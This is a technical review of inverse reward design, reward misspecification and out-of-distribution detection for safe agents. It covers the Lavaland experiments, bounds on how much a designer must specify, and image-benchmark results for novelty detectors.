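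Outside toy examples, Z is very hard to compute because every possible v requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first replaces the integral with a sum over sampled weights. The second replaces it with an integral over training paths, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from demonstrations. The robot plans with the designed weights on the training lawn, then treats the result as β expert demonstrations.

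### Lava and blue paint

Now let feature k be the amount of lava on a path, and suppose the training lawn has none. Then φ̃ₖ(v) = 0 for every v, and

wᵀφ̃(v) = Σ_{j≠k} wⱼφ̃ⱼ(v).

The lava weight wₖ has dropped out of the exponent, and it has dropped out of Z for the same reason. The likelihood depends only on the remaining weights, w₋ₖ, so call it L(w₋ₖ). If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, so that P(w) = P(wₖ)P(w₋ₖ), the posterior is

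P(wₖ, w₋ₖ | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(wₖ) · L(w₋ₖ)P(w₋ₖ).

Integrating over w₋ₖ leaves P(wₖ | w̃, M̃) = P(wₖ), so the posterior on the lava weight equals the prior. Both approximations give the same result because they also use only the features of training paths.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the robot can't trust the designed weight on lava, since any weight would have produced the same behaviour in training. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) list this as a limitation of their extension of inverse reward design.

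The derivation would be the same for blue paint or any other feature missing from the training lawn, so the designed reward contains no information that could distinguish lava from paint. Any difference in how the robot treats them comes from the prior.

In the two-route lawn, suppose the strip of new ground on the short route is worth −10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The short route then has an expected value of 1 − 10p, against 0.7 for the long one, so the robot should detour when p exceeds 0.03. That threshold is the reward lost by detouring, 0.3, divided by the possible loss, 10, and it is the same whether the strip is lava or paint. To avoid lava and drive over paint, the robot needs a p above 0.03 for ground that glows and below 0.03 for ground that is blue. Those probabilities have to come from somewhere other than the designer's weights for dirt and grass.

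The model also discards the lava weight that the designer wrote, because it assumes she chose each weight only for its effect on behaviour in training. This is usually desirable, since a zero may only mean that she forgot lava. But if she imagined lava without putting any on the map, and deliberately wrote −10, the inference discards that information too.

A feature's weight can cancel out even when the feature is present in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same vector to the features of every training path leaves the posterior unchanged. If feature k has the same total c on every path, the factor exp(βwₖc) appears in both the numerator and Z and cancels. If the lawn was equally warm everywhere and all paths took equally long, the robot learns nothing about how the owner feels about heat.

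More generally, the likelihood is flat along any direction in which all the training paths have the same total. These directions closely resemble the Covariate Space of Long and colleagues. A trained classifier ignores a change along such a direction, but inverse reward design leaves the weight as uncertain as it was under the prior, so a cautious planner treats the same change as a possible danger.

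Independence of the prior is the assumption to question. Without it,

P(wₖ | w̃, M̃) = ∫ P(wₖ | w₋ₖ) P(w₋ₖ | w̃, M̃) dw₋ₖ,

and the designed reward can affect the robot's belief about a new feature through a familiar one. For instance, if owners who protect their grass usually protect their flower beds as well, a penalty on grass is some evidence of a penalty on flowers. This is probably how a human gardener would reason. But the link between grass and flowers has to be in the prior already, since no lawn of dirt and grass could reveal it.

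### Two sensors that used to agree

The designed reward can also fail to determine the intended weights when every feature is familiar, as with the robot whose two sensors agreed throughout training. Let a be the intended weight on the first sensor's target reading and b the weight on the second's. Every training path has equal totals for the two readings, so its reward depends only on a + b. If the sum is 1, the designer could have meant (a, b) to be (1, 0), (0, 1) or anything between them. The designed reward is evidence only about the sum, so beliefs about how it divides between a and b depend on the prior.

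After deployment, the sensors disagree about the lava cells. A lava cell is worth −0.2 if the intended reward uses only the first sensor, which reads lava as grass, and 1 if it uses only the second, which reads lava as the target. A robot that takes the designed reward literally may drive straight to the lava if that reward happens to put all its weight on the second sensor. A cautious robot goes to the real target, which is worth 1 in both cases because the sensors agree about it.

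Checking each reading separately would not have flagged these cells, because only the combination is new. This is also a better case for inverse reward design than the lava strip, because the robot has learned enough to rely on its reward wherever the sensors agree and needs to be careful only where they don't.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld whose intended reward favored reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The four conditions differed in what the robot observed and where the designed reward came from.

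| Condition | What the robot observes in each cell | Designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each of the four terrains, including lava | Random weights on the indicators |
| Reward hacking | Three readings from each of two sensors | Random weights on the six readings |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain | A linear regression fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target |
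| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers | +1, +0.1 or −0.2, according to whether a classifier labels the cell target, dirt or grass |

The first two conditions are unrealistic because they give the robot a signal for lava, which the designer never thought of. The other two have no such signal. With raw observations, the robot can still be uncertain about lava because the typical values for dirt, grass and target differ from one another in at most two of the 50 dimensions. A reward can therefore give lava almost any value without changing the average value it gives the familiar terrains, so rewards that penalise lava are about as plausible as the one the designer wrote.

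The experimenters compared a robot that took the designed reward literally with one that used inverse reward design and cautious planning, and measured the share of runs in which each entered a lava cell. The second robot entered lava less often in the two indicator conditions, and the results with raw observations were essentially the same. With classifier features, every method did much worse.

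The paper gives two reasons. A literal robot plans on a map labelled by the classifier, so there is a fair chance that at least one lava cell is labelled "target" and attracts the robot. Inverse reward design does worse because the behaviour it has to explain comes from those labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers. It must find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward is, and the first task is much easier when the designed reward is itself linear.

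These results are good evidence that the method can detect when a reward has no basis, but not that it can distinguish reward-relevant novelty from harmless novelty. Lava was the only new terrain in the test maps, so a robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar cell would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intended this, because they think a conservative robot should avoid kinds of cell it has never seen. If they had added 5% blue paint, the derivation above suggests that the robot would have avoided the paint too, unless the prior happened to favour it.

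### Planning for the worst case

The robot's caution depends on the planner as well as the posterior. Maximising expected reward means planning with the average weights. In the example where the strip is worth −10 or 0, the average is negative and can justify a detour. But with a prior symmetric around zero, the average lava weight is zero, and the robot drives into the lava no matter how uncertain it is.

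Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights wᵢ from the posterior and choose the path whose worst reward over the sample is highest:

ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ).

In a more conservative version, the robot takes the minimum separately at each step, so the worst weights can differ from cell to cell. This version did better in a preliminary comparison, probably because it needs only one pessimistic sample per terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every terrain at once.

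The 3% threshold no longer applies under worst-case planning. If the paint on the short route has a 1% chance of being worth −10, a robot that maximises expected reward drives over it. A worst-case planner detours if any sample contains the −10. With 100 samples, this happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 1,000 samples it is almost certain. A larger sample normally makes a calculation more accurate, but here it makes the robot avoid anything that the prior doesn't rule out as harmful.

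The worst case also depends on what the robot compares each reward with. Suppose the sample contains two sets of weights. Under the first, the new strip is harmless and the short route is worth 1. Under the second, the strip is lava and the short route is worth −9. The long route is worth 0.7 under both, so it has the better worst case and the robot takes it. If the robot instead measures every reward relative to the short route, the short route is worth 0 under both sets. The long route is worth −0.3 under the first and 9.7 under the second, so its worst case is −0.3, and the robot drives across the strip. Subtracting the short route's reward reverses the robot's decision, but it would not change the choice of a planner that uses averages.

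Reward error needed a reference point too, but only so that its size would mean something. Here the choice decides which way the robot goes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three options:

- The robot's starting state has a value of zero, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- The average features from training have a value of zero, so an uncertain robot tries to reproduce what it would have experienced there.
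- Each set of weights has its own offset, which depends on how much reward is available across all paths. The robot then prefers paths that compare well with the alternatives under every set.

The training average worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that a familiar kind of path was usually available, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

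Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good novelties, such as a giant pot of gold. If the posterior for gold's reward is just a broad prior, some sample will make gold as bad as lava. Flagging the gold is reasonable, but treating every flag as a reason to stay away is a mistake. They expect asking the designer to be the better response.

### More questions and more lawns

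Mindermann and colleagues start from a different gap in the evidence. In their example, Alice designs a reward for a program that buys plane tickets. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights until the program buys the right ticket, a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she left out overnight flights. Next time, the program buys a cheap overnight ticket.

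Unlike lava, overnight flights were available in training, but the program never bought one by mistake. Alice's final reward shows which flight she likes best, but little about how she would rank the others. Mindermann and colleagues therefore ask her to choose between small sets of reward functions. In one question, both rewards ignore layovers, but the first leads to a $6 overnight flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2.

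Their program selects the questions with the highest expected information about the intended reward. They tested it on ticket buying, with 100 flights described by 20 features, and on a navigation task with 20 hot and cold objects whose weights the robot had to learn. In a test of question size, after as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. The designers were simulated and chose according to the same likelihood that the program used to interpret their choices, so the experiments don't show how well real people would answer.

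No question of this kind can reveal the reward's weight on lava if the training environment contains no lava, because every candidate reward leads to a lava-free path there. The robot can use active queries to learn more about options that were available but not chosen. Learning about options that were never available requires changing the environment, and Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing environments for that purpose.

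Using several training environments is a step in that direction. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer writes a separate reward w̃ᵢ for each environment M̃ᵢ, and the posterior multiplies the evidence:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N, M̃₁, …, M̃_N) ∝ [∏ᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)] · P(w).

This assumes that, given what she wants, the designer chooses each reward independently of the others. A weight stays at its prior only if its feature is uninformative in all N environments. To be informative, a feature still has to vary within at least one environment. If one road is entirely dry and another entirely wet, wetness by itself cancels from both factors. The designer can still reveal that she wants the car to slow down in the wet, because speed varies on the wet road.

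The method also made design easier for people. Across a gridworld study and a study with a robot arm, participants took 51.4% less time on average than when they tuned one reward for all the environments, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the gridworld study, however, participants saw the desired path and were asked to design a reward that would produce it. They had no intentions of their own that they might forget to include, so the study measures how well people can express a known goal.

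### How much a designer would have to specify

If lawns are added one at a time, how much information would be enough? In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on that amount for a very capable agent that knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the designed reward r̂. The intended reward r* gives each outcome o a value between −1 and 1.

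The bound compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts without any information about its environment or its goal does little harm, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies there. Call the best expected value of such a policy V₀. An agent that competently pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Call its expected value V̄ and the standard deviation σ̄. Marklund and colleagues choose a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀ and count anything below it as catastrophic. Let p_att(o) be the probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about outcome o. If the agent's expected value is at least V†, then

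I(r*; r̂) ≥ [1 / sup_o p_att(o)] · d_KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits the designed reward carries about the intended reward. The divergence d_KL measures how different two biased coins are, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. d_KL grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The other factor accounts for the possibility that this outcome is impossible in the actual environment, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

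For example, with V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a million, the designed reward must carry at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, so the theorem alone doesn't show that safe rewards are impractical. Marklund and colleagues conclude that they are, but they rely on estimates that are much less certain than the proof. They estimate that one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

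The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, that the intended reward is independent of what is attainable, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. The last assumption is the strongest, because it extends the independent prior of inverse reward design from unseen features to all outcomes. An agent that learns that one path through lava is bad therefore learns nothing about the next one.

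A second theorem relaxes this by dividing the outcomes into known cells, with rewards that are constant within each cell and independent between cells. Of these reward models, this one comes closest to a label set. A new outcome in a known cell is like a blurred dog, because the old value still applies. An outcome in a cell the designer never valued is like a fox. The bound has the same form, but it uses the attainability of a cell instead of the attainability of an outcome.

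Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes may hardly help, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together. This seems too pessimistic for many tasks. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 ways of reaching the target over dirt, each possible on 0.1% of lawns, independently of the rest. Then at least one is possible on about 63% of lawns, and the factor in the bound falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. The truth is probably between these extremes, and how much a designer must specify then depends on how far her values carry over from one outcome to another.

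They also prove that a reward with very little information can still be useful if the agent's policy has to stay close to the uninformed ones. In that case, for any K above zero, some reward with at most K bits does better than V₀, as long as the uninformed policies are not all equally good. Their other suggestion is to keep updating the reward while the agent acts.

### What a detector can learn without examples of novelty

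A similar theoretical obstacle arises if the designer instead trains an ordinary novelty detector and has the robot stop whenever the detector raises an alarm. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider an algorithm that trains only on ID examples. They call OOD detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

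If every combination is possible, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the detector has no choice between accepting and rejecting. This is because familiar and novel images can overlap. Suppose an image is equally common among familiar and novel photographs. The detector should accept it if 10% of test images are novel, and flag it if 90% are. The training set is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can be close to optimal in both.

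Ruling out overlap isn't sufficient. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for ID and OOD data that never coincide, under three conditions:

- For every input, at least one of the available detectors would flag it.
- The detectors can accept arbitrarily many different inputs.
- The set of detectors has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs it can divide up in every possible way.

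A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification can be learned, but it doesn't guarantee the same for detecting novel data. Novel data could turn up anywhere outside the familiar region, and a limited set of detectors can't fit every shape that region might have. A similar result holds for AUROC.

Detection becomes learnable when the possibilities are narrower. For standard fully connected neural networks, when familiar and novel data don't overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and even then it requires a large model. When there are finitely many ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single detector is nearly optimal on both the familiar data and all the novel data that might accompany it. This condition is called compatibility. Fang and colleagues conclude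 that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one amount of data to suffice in every case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount vary. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, so the dispute is partly about which kind of guarantee to require.

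In both theories, the training data don't determine what lies outside them, so each theory needs an added assumption. For a detector, it is a restriction on what novel data can look like, and for a reward, it is a prior on the weights of new features. But the detector theorems concern only whether an input is novel. A detector that is perfect by the theorems' standard would flag both lava and blue paint, and the robot would still have no reason to avoid the lava but cross the paint.

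Many detectors use a more specific assumption, that unusual inputs have a low probability density. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this can fail even if the detector knows the true density. Density depends on how one records the data. If f is an invertible change of representation, then

p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x) · |∂f/∂x|⁻¹,

where the last factor corrects for how much f stretches the space around x.

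Suppose 90% of the readings from a ground sensor are spread evenly between 0 and 9, and the other 10% between 9 and 9.5. The densities are 0.1 and 0.2, so the second group looks more ordinary. Recalibrating the sensor can make the interval from 9 to 9.5 ten times as wide without losing or adding any information. The density of the second group then drops to 0.02, so the same patches of ground now look like the most unusual ones on the lawn.

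Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. If the density is positive everywhere on a convex space, some continuous, invertible change of representation gives the points any chosen continuous pattern of densities that stays above a positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, another such change swaps the densities of any two interior points without changing the overall distribution. Removing irrelevant features doesn't solve the problem, because one can stretch the relevant features too. A designer who drops colour and keeps temperature still has to choose a scale for temperature.

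The proofs show that bad representations exist, but not that cameras normally produce them. Le Lan and Dinh also start from the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the verdict on an input should not depend on how it is represented. Someone with good reasons for using a particular representation could reject that principle, although Le Lan and Dinh note that researchers rarely give such reasons. The proofs apply to continuous data, but there is similar freedom in choosing how to divide text or pixels into discrete units.

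They doubt the assumption in Fang and colleagues' more favourable setting that familiar and novel images do not overlap, because even slight Gaussian noise gives every possible image some density. If they are right, the detector theorems that assume separation describe an idealised case.

One proposed remedy is to divide the density of familiar data by the density of a background distribution. The stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels, so the ratio is the same in every representation. But someone has to specify the background distribution, which is a guess about what anomalies look like.

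Inverse reward design has the same weakness in its prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a linear reward, and they note that if the robot recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would be close to the intended one. Units matter even when a linear reward fits. Suppose every weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot encounters a strip of blue paint 1 metre long. The standard deviation of the strip's reward is 1 if the robot records length in metres and 100 if it uses centimetres, so a worst-case planner using centimetres will take a much longer detour to avoid the paint.

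## Image benchmarks that ask for both detection and tolerance

Inverse reward design and ordinary novelty detection both need an assumption that the training data can't supply. People who build image benchmarks supply one by hand when they decide which new pictures a classifier should accept and which a detector should flag. Most earlier tests didn't measure whether familiar classes with a changed appearance were accepted, because they left out such images or counted them as OOD. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) consider it a contradiction to count these images as OOD, since a classifier is supposed to generalise to them.

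Full-spectrum benchmarks divide test images into four groups. A good detector flags near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) and far-OOD images. It accepts both training in-distribution (ID) images, which come from the same source as the training set, and covariate-shifted ID images, which show known classes with a changed appearance.

### Who decided what belongs

Yang, Zhou and Liu filled the groups for three tasks, mostly with existing data sets.

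| Group | DIGITS | OBJECTS | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ID | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Chest X-rays from an image bank in Valencia |
| Covariate-shifted ID | USPS (postal digits), SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10-C (corrupted copies), ImageNet-10 (the same ten classes from another collection) | Chest X-rays from two other sources, ActMed and Hannover |
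| Near-OOD | notMNIST (letters), FashionMNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (other objects) | Bone X-rays, COVID CT images |
| Far-OOD | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, Places365 (scenery) | MNIST, FashionMNIST, textures, CIFAR-100-C | MNIST, CIFAR-10, textures, Tiny-ImageNet |

Filling the table required some fine judgments. For ImageNet-10, Yang, Zhou and Liu manually chose five ImageNet categories to match each CIFAR-10 class, and the five for dogs include the African hunting dog. The near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 include wolves. A detector therefore has to accept the hunting dog and flag the wolf, even though the wolf is more closely related to pet dogs.

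In the COVID benchmark, the classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 infection from 2,443 positive and 2,501 negative X-rays. The detector should tolerate X-rays from another hospital, which uses different machines, but flag the 200 bone X-rays. A doctor could easily justify this, because chest X-rays, unlike bone X-rays, can help show whether a patient has COVID-19. That reason depends on what the classifier is for, and you couldn't find it by measuring the pixels.

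The 544 CT images are a harder case. If a CT image shows an infected lung, "positive" is the correct label, so this would be covariate shift by the label-set definition. But Yang, Zhou and Liu count the CT images as belonging to completely different classes. That makes sense if the hospital bought a system for reading X-rays, but it depends on the system's intended use, which isn't in the list of labels.

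All 375 X-rays from the other two sources are positive, so the benchmark can't show whether a detector would accept an X-ray of a healthy lung from Hannover. A detector that scored positive cases as more familiar than negative ones would appear to tolerate new hospitals.

### SEM: subtracting the style

Yang, Zhou and Liu also propose a score, SEM, that is meant to respond only to meaning. Let x be the features that a trained network extracts from an image in its final layers. They suppose that x combines semantic features x_s with non-semantic features x_n, and that the two are independent:

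p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n).

It follows that

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n).

To estimate x_n, they use the network's first layer. This layer has C channels, each of which records how strongly some simple pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, is present at each position in a grid of height H and width W. If z_{c,h,w} is the value of channel c at position (h, w), the channel's mean and standard deviation are

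μ_c = (1/HW) Σ_{h,w} z_{c,h,w} and σ_c = √[(1/HW) Σ_{h,w} (z_{c,h,w} − μ_c)²].

The vector x_n = [μ, σ] lists the mean and standard deviation of every channel. It discards where things are in the picture and keeps overall properties such as contrast, which is why researchers who study image style use the same statistics. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the training images estimates each of p(x) and p(x_n). A high SEM value means that an image is familiar.

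For example, suppose dog content has probability 0.2 and fox content 0.01, while a sharp style has probability 0.5 and a blurred style 0.01. Then p(x) is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for a blurred dog and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for a sharp fox, so a detector that uses p(x) ranks the dog as more novel. Dividing by the style probability, p(x_n), leaves 0.2 for the dog and 0.01 for the fox, which correctly ranks the fox as more novel.

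This depends on the independence assumption. In general, log p(x) − log p(x_n) equals log p(x_s | x_n), the familiarity of the content given the style. Suppose colour counts as style and a lawn robot's training pictures are 49% green blades, 49% smooth brown dirt, 1% brown blades and 1% smooth green ground. Green grass then scores log(0.49/0.5) ≈ −0.02, and dead, brown grass scores log(0.01/0.5) ≈ −3.9. If content and style were independent, both would score log 0.5 ≈ −0.7. Because colour is correlated with class here, SEM scores dead grass as novel, even though it is still grass and the score was meant to ignore changes of colour.

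A more dangerous failure occurs if two kinds of ground differ only in style. Suppose some lava has the same lumpy surface as dirt and differs only in its glow. The glow changes the brightness and colour statistics of the first layer, so SEM divides it out, and the lava gets the same score as dirt. This can happen even if independence holds in the training pictures, because the premise that style has no meaning is false here.

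On the benchmarks, SEM did much better than the energy score, a common baseline. The energy score is the log of the summed exponentials of the classifier's raw class scores, and an image counts as novel when no class fits it well. The table gives the average AUROC for each group.

| Benchmark | Near-OOD, energy | Near-OOD, SEM | Far-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | 31.6% | 88.5% | 54.2% | 69.7% |
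| OBJECTS | 65.9% | 75.7% | 67.0% | 78.4% |
| COVID | 45.5% | 97.2% | 53.2% | 81.7% |

The energy score's result on DIGITS is far below chance. Of the 45,330 ID test images, 35,330 are postal digits or house numbers, and the energy score mostly ranks these as more novel than letters drawn in the style of MNIST. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, it also accepts 99.99% of the letters, while SEM accepts 10.9%.

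SEM still performs surprisingly badly in some cases. Trained on chest X-rays, it separates them from CIFAR-10's photographs of frogs and ships with an AUROC of only 52.5%. Dividing by p(x_n) also contributes less than one would expect from the headline numbers. On DIGITS, it adds about one point for near-OOD, where p(x) alone already reaches 87.3%. It adds nine points for far-OOD, but the style term alone reaches 72.6% there, slightly better than the complete score.

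In the traditional test, where MNIST is the only ID data, the style term alone achieves an AUROC of at least 99.7% on all six new-class data sets. A detector can therefore pass that test without using any information about whether a picture shows a digit. SEM, which removes style information, falls to 77.3% on textures.

### OpenOOD v1.5: the same detectors in both settings

OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, offers a much broader comparison. It supports 40 methods, including scores computed from an already trained classifier, training procedures with or without outlier examples, and data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images. Its four standard benchmarks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K as training data.

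The two ImageNet benchmarks use the same near-OOD sets: SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its creators selected by hand. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). The full-spectrum versions keep these sets and add three collections to the ID side. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption at five severities, ImageNet-R has drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-V2 has photographs gathered by repeating the original collection process.

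*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists full-spectrum results for each data set. Averaging these by group allows a comparison with Zhang and colleagues' standard results for ImageNet-1K. All the methods in the table work on an already trained classifier.

| Method | What the score uses | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
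|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Largest class probability | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| Energy | All raw class scores | 75.9% | 56.6% | 89.5% | 73.4% |
| KNN | Distance to nearby training images | 71.1% | 51.8% | 90.2% | 76.0% |
| ReAct | Energy, after capping very strong internal signals | 77.4% | 59.9% | 93.7% | 82.8% |
| SHE | Similarity to a stored pattern for the class | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |
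| GradNorm | Size of a gradient of the network | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |

All six methods perform worse in the full-spectrum setting than in the standard one, and their ranking changes. For near-OOD, ReAct is best in the standard setting and GradNorm is best in the full-spectrum setting, where KNN is barely better than guessing.

The full-spectrum figures also understate how badly the detectors handle a change of appearance, because nearly half of the ID images are ordinary. There are 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 changed ones: 10,000 corrupted images, 30,000 renditions and 10,000 new photographs. AUROC is an average over pairs of ID and OOD images, so we can calculate it for the changed images alone. For MSP it is (95 × 60.8 − 45 × 76.0)/50 ≈ 47%, and the same calculation gives about 35% for KNN and 53% for GradNorm. Given one changed image of a known class and one near-OOD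 image, these detectors can't reliably tell which is from the new class, and KNN usually picks the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fault, partly because flagging a changed image of a known class keeps the classifier from using its ability to generalise. The classifier's low accuracy on changed images weakens this argument. It labels 76.2% of the ordinary images correctly but only 54.4% of all the ID images, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the changed ones. A detector that flagged them would prevent about two errors for every correct answer it withheld.

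Many of these flags are therefore correct for failure detection, as a flag for the foggy lawn would be. Rewarding tolerance makes sense only if the system can handle what it tolerates, so a benchmark that does this should report the classifier's accuracy next to the detector's AUROC. Otherwise a designer might choose a detector that scores well by accepting images the classifier gets wrong.

Some methods lose less than others, such as MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy and falls only from 72.9% to 66.2% for near-OOD. Data augmentation also helps. With AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies, SHE rises from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best full-spectrum near-OOD result in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. By choosing the alterations, the designer tells the network which changes should not affect the label. The classifier's overall accuracy on the ID images also rises,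 from 54.4% to 57.5%, so some of the extra tolerance is justified.

Larger models may also help. Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. With a simple classifier on top, it did better than a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet labels, for both OOD groups and in both settings.

### More recent methods

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, ranked activation shift (RAS), corrects the strength of a network's internal signals before the energy score uses them. It sorts the signals in the second-to-last layer by strength and replaces each one with the average signal of that rank in the training images. If those averages are 6, 3 and 2, an image's signals of (9, 1, 4) become (6, 2, 3). The signals keep their order, but their overall level now matches that of the training images. One might expect this to remove effects such as low contrast.

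RAS improves only a little on the plain energy score. Across the five OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, its average AUROC is 86.6% in the standard setting and 70.3% in the full-spectrum setting, compared with 84.0% and 66.7% for plain energy. ASH, an older method that removes weak signals and rescales the rest, reaches 76.3% in the full-spectrum setting, though RAS needs no tuning and works on more kinds of network than ASH. On SSB-hard, the most difficult set, RAS scores 51.5% in the full-spectrum setting, slightly below plain energy.

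*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses training examples to teach a classifier the distinction. Its method, SONA, uses an image generator to replace the subject of an in-distribution image while preserving the surroundings, for instance turning a barn into an airliner. SONA finds the subject by comparing the generator's predictions with and without the class name. It treats the regions where the name makes the most difference as meaning and those where it makes the least as nuisance. The classifier then learns to give confident predictions for the original and uncertain ones for the altered copy.

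On the 200-class ImageNet subset, SONA reaches 88.4% for near-OOD and 95.9% for far-OOD in the standard setting, compared with 82.5% and 90.9% for the energy score after ordinary training. Without the step that actively preserves the nuisance regions, near-OOD drops to 84.6%. So it helps to show a network images in which the meaning changes but the surroundings stay familiar. A robot's designer could do the same with pictures of terrain, but would have to know which replacements change the intended reward.

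Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, study *joint shift*, in which bad weather or a faulty camera affects images of known and new classes alike. Full-spectrum tests compare a blurred dog (a known class) with a sharp fox (a new one), so image quality is misleading. In the joint-shift test, both animals are blurred, so image quality doesn't help tell the known class from the new one.

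Their method, DART, receives a stream of unlabelled images in batches and keeps two reference points in the network's feature space, one for known classes and one for new ones. It divides the first batch by maximum softmax probability and averages each part. After that, it scores each image as

1 − d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD),

where d_ID and d_OOD are the distances to the two points. An image three times as far from the OOD point as from the ID point scores 0.75. DART divides the batch again by these scores, moves the points towards the new averages and combines the results from several layers. It also checks periodically whether the two points have changed places.

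With ImageNet as the training data and 15 severe corruptions, DART has an average AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for ODIN, the next best method. Methods that compare images with stored training data do especially badly. KNN falls from 75.9% on clean images to 37.8% on corrupted ones, and ViM, which combines class scores with a distance from the training features, falls from 87.6% to 30.3%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, OODD has a higher AUROC than DART, 83.6% against 77.7%.

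These results depend on the mix of images in the stream. In the main experiments, half of every batch is OOD, and all of the OOD images come from one data set. Lee and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a car is far more likely to encounter a new vehicle than a medical scan. When they mix all five OOD sets, the AUROC drops to 68.1%. DART also always divides a batch in two, so if every image showed a known class but half were foggy, it might separate the foggy images from the clear ones.

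DART needs a group of similar novelties, which is a serious restriction for a robot because the first strip of lava it meets is a single example. DART is better suited to a machine that can observe many unfamiliar things from a safe distance before it has to act on any of them.

### What "near" and "far" measure

The benchmarks often assign the labels "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" by appearance, although the terms suggest a distance in meaning. In DIGITS, clothes are near-OOD because their pictures share MNIST's style of background, while scenery is far-OOD. A shirt is no closer in meaning to the number seven than a mountain is. In OBJECTS, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and its corrupted copy, CIFAR-100-C, is far-OOD. Blurring a picture of a wolf can therefore move it from near-OOD to far-OOD, even though a blurred frog still counts as a frog.

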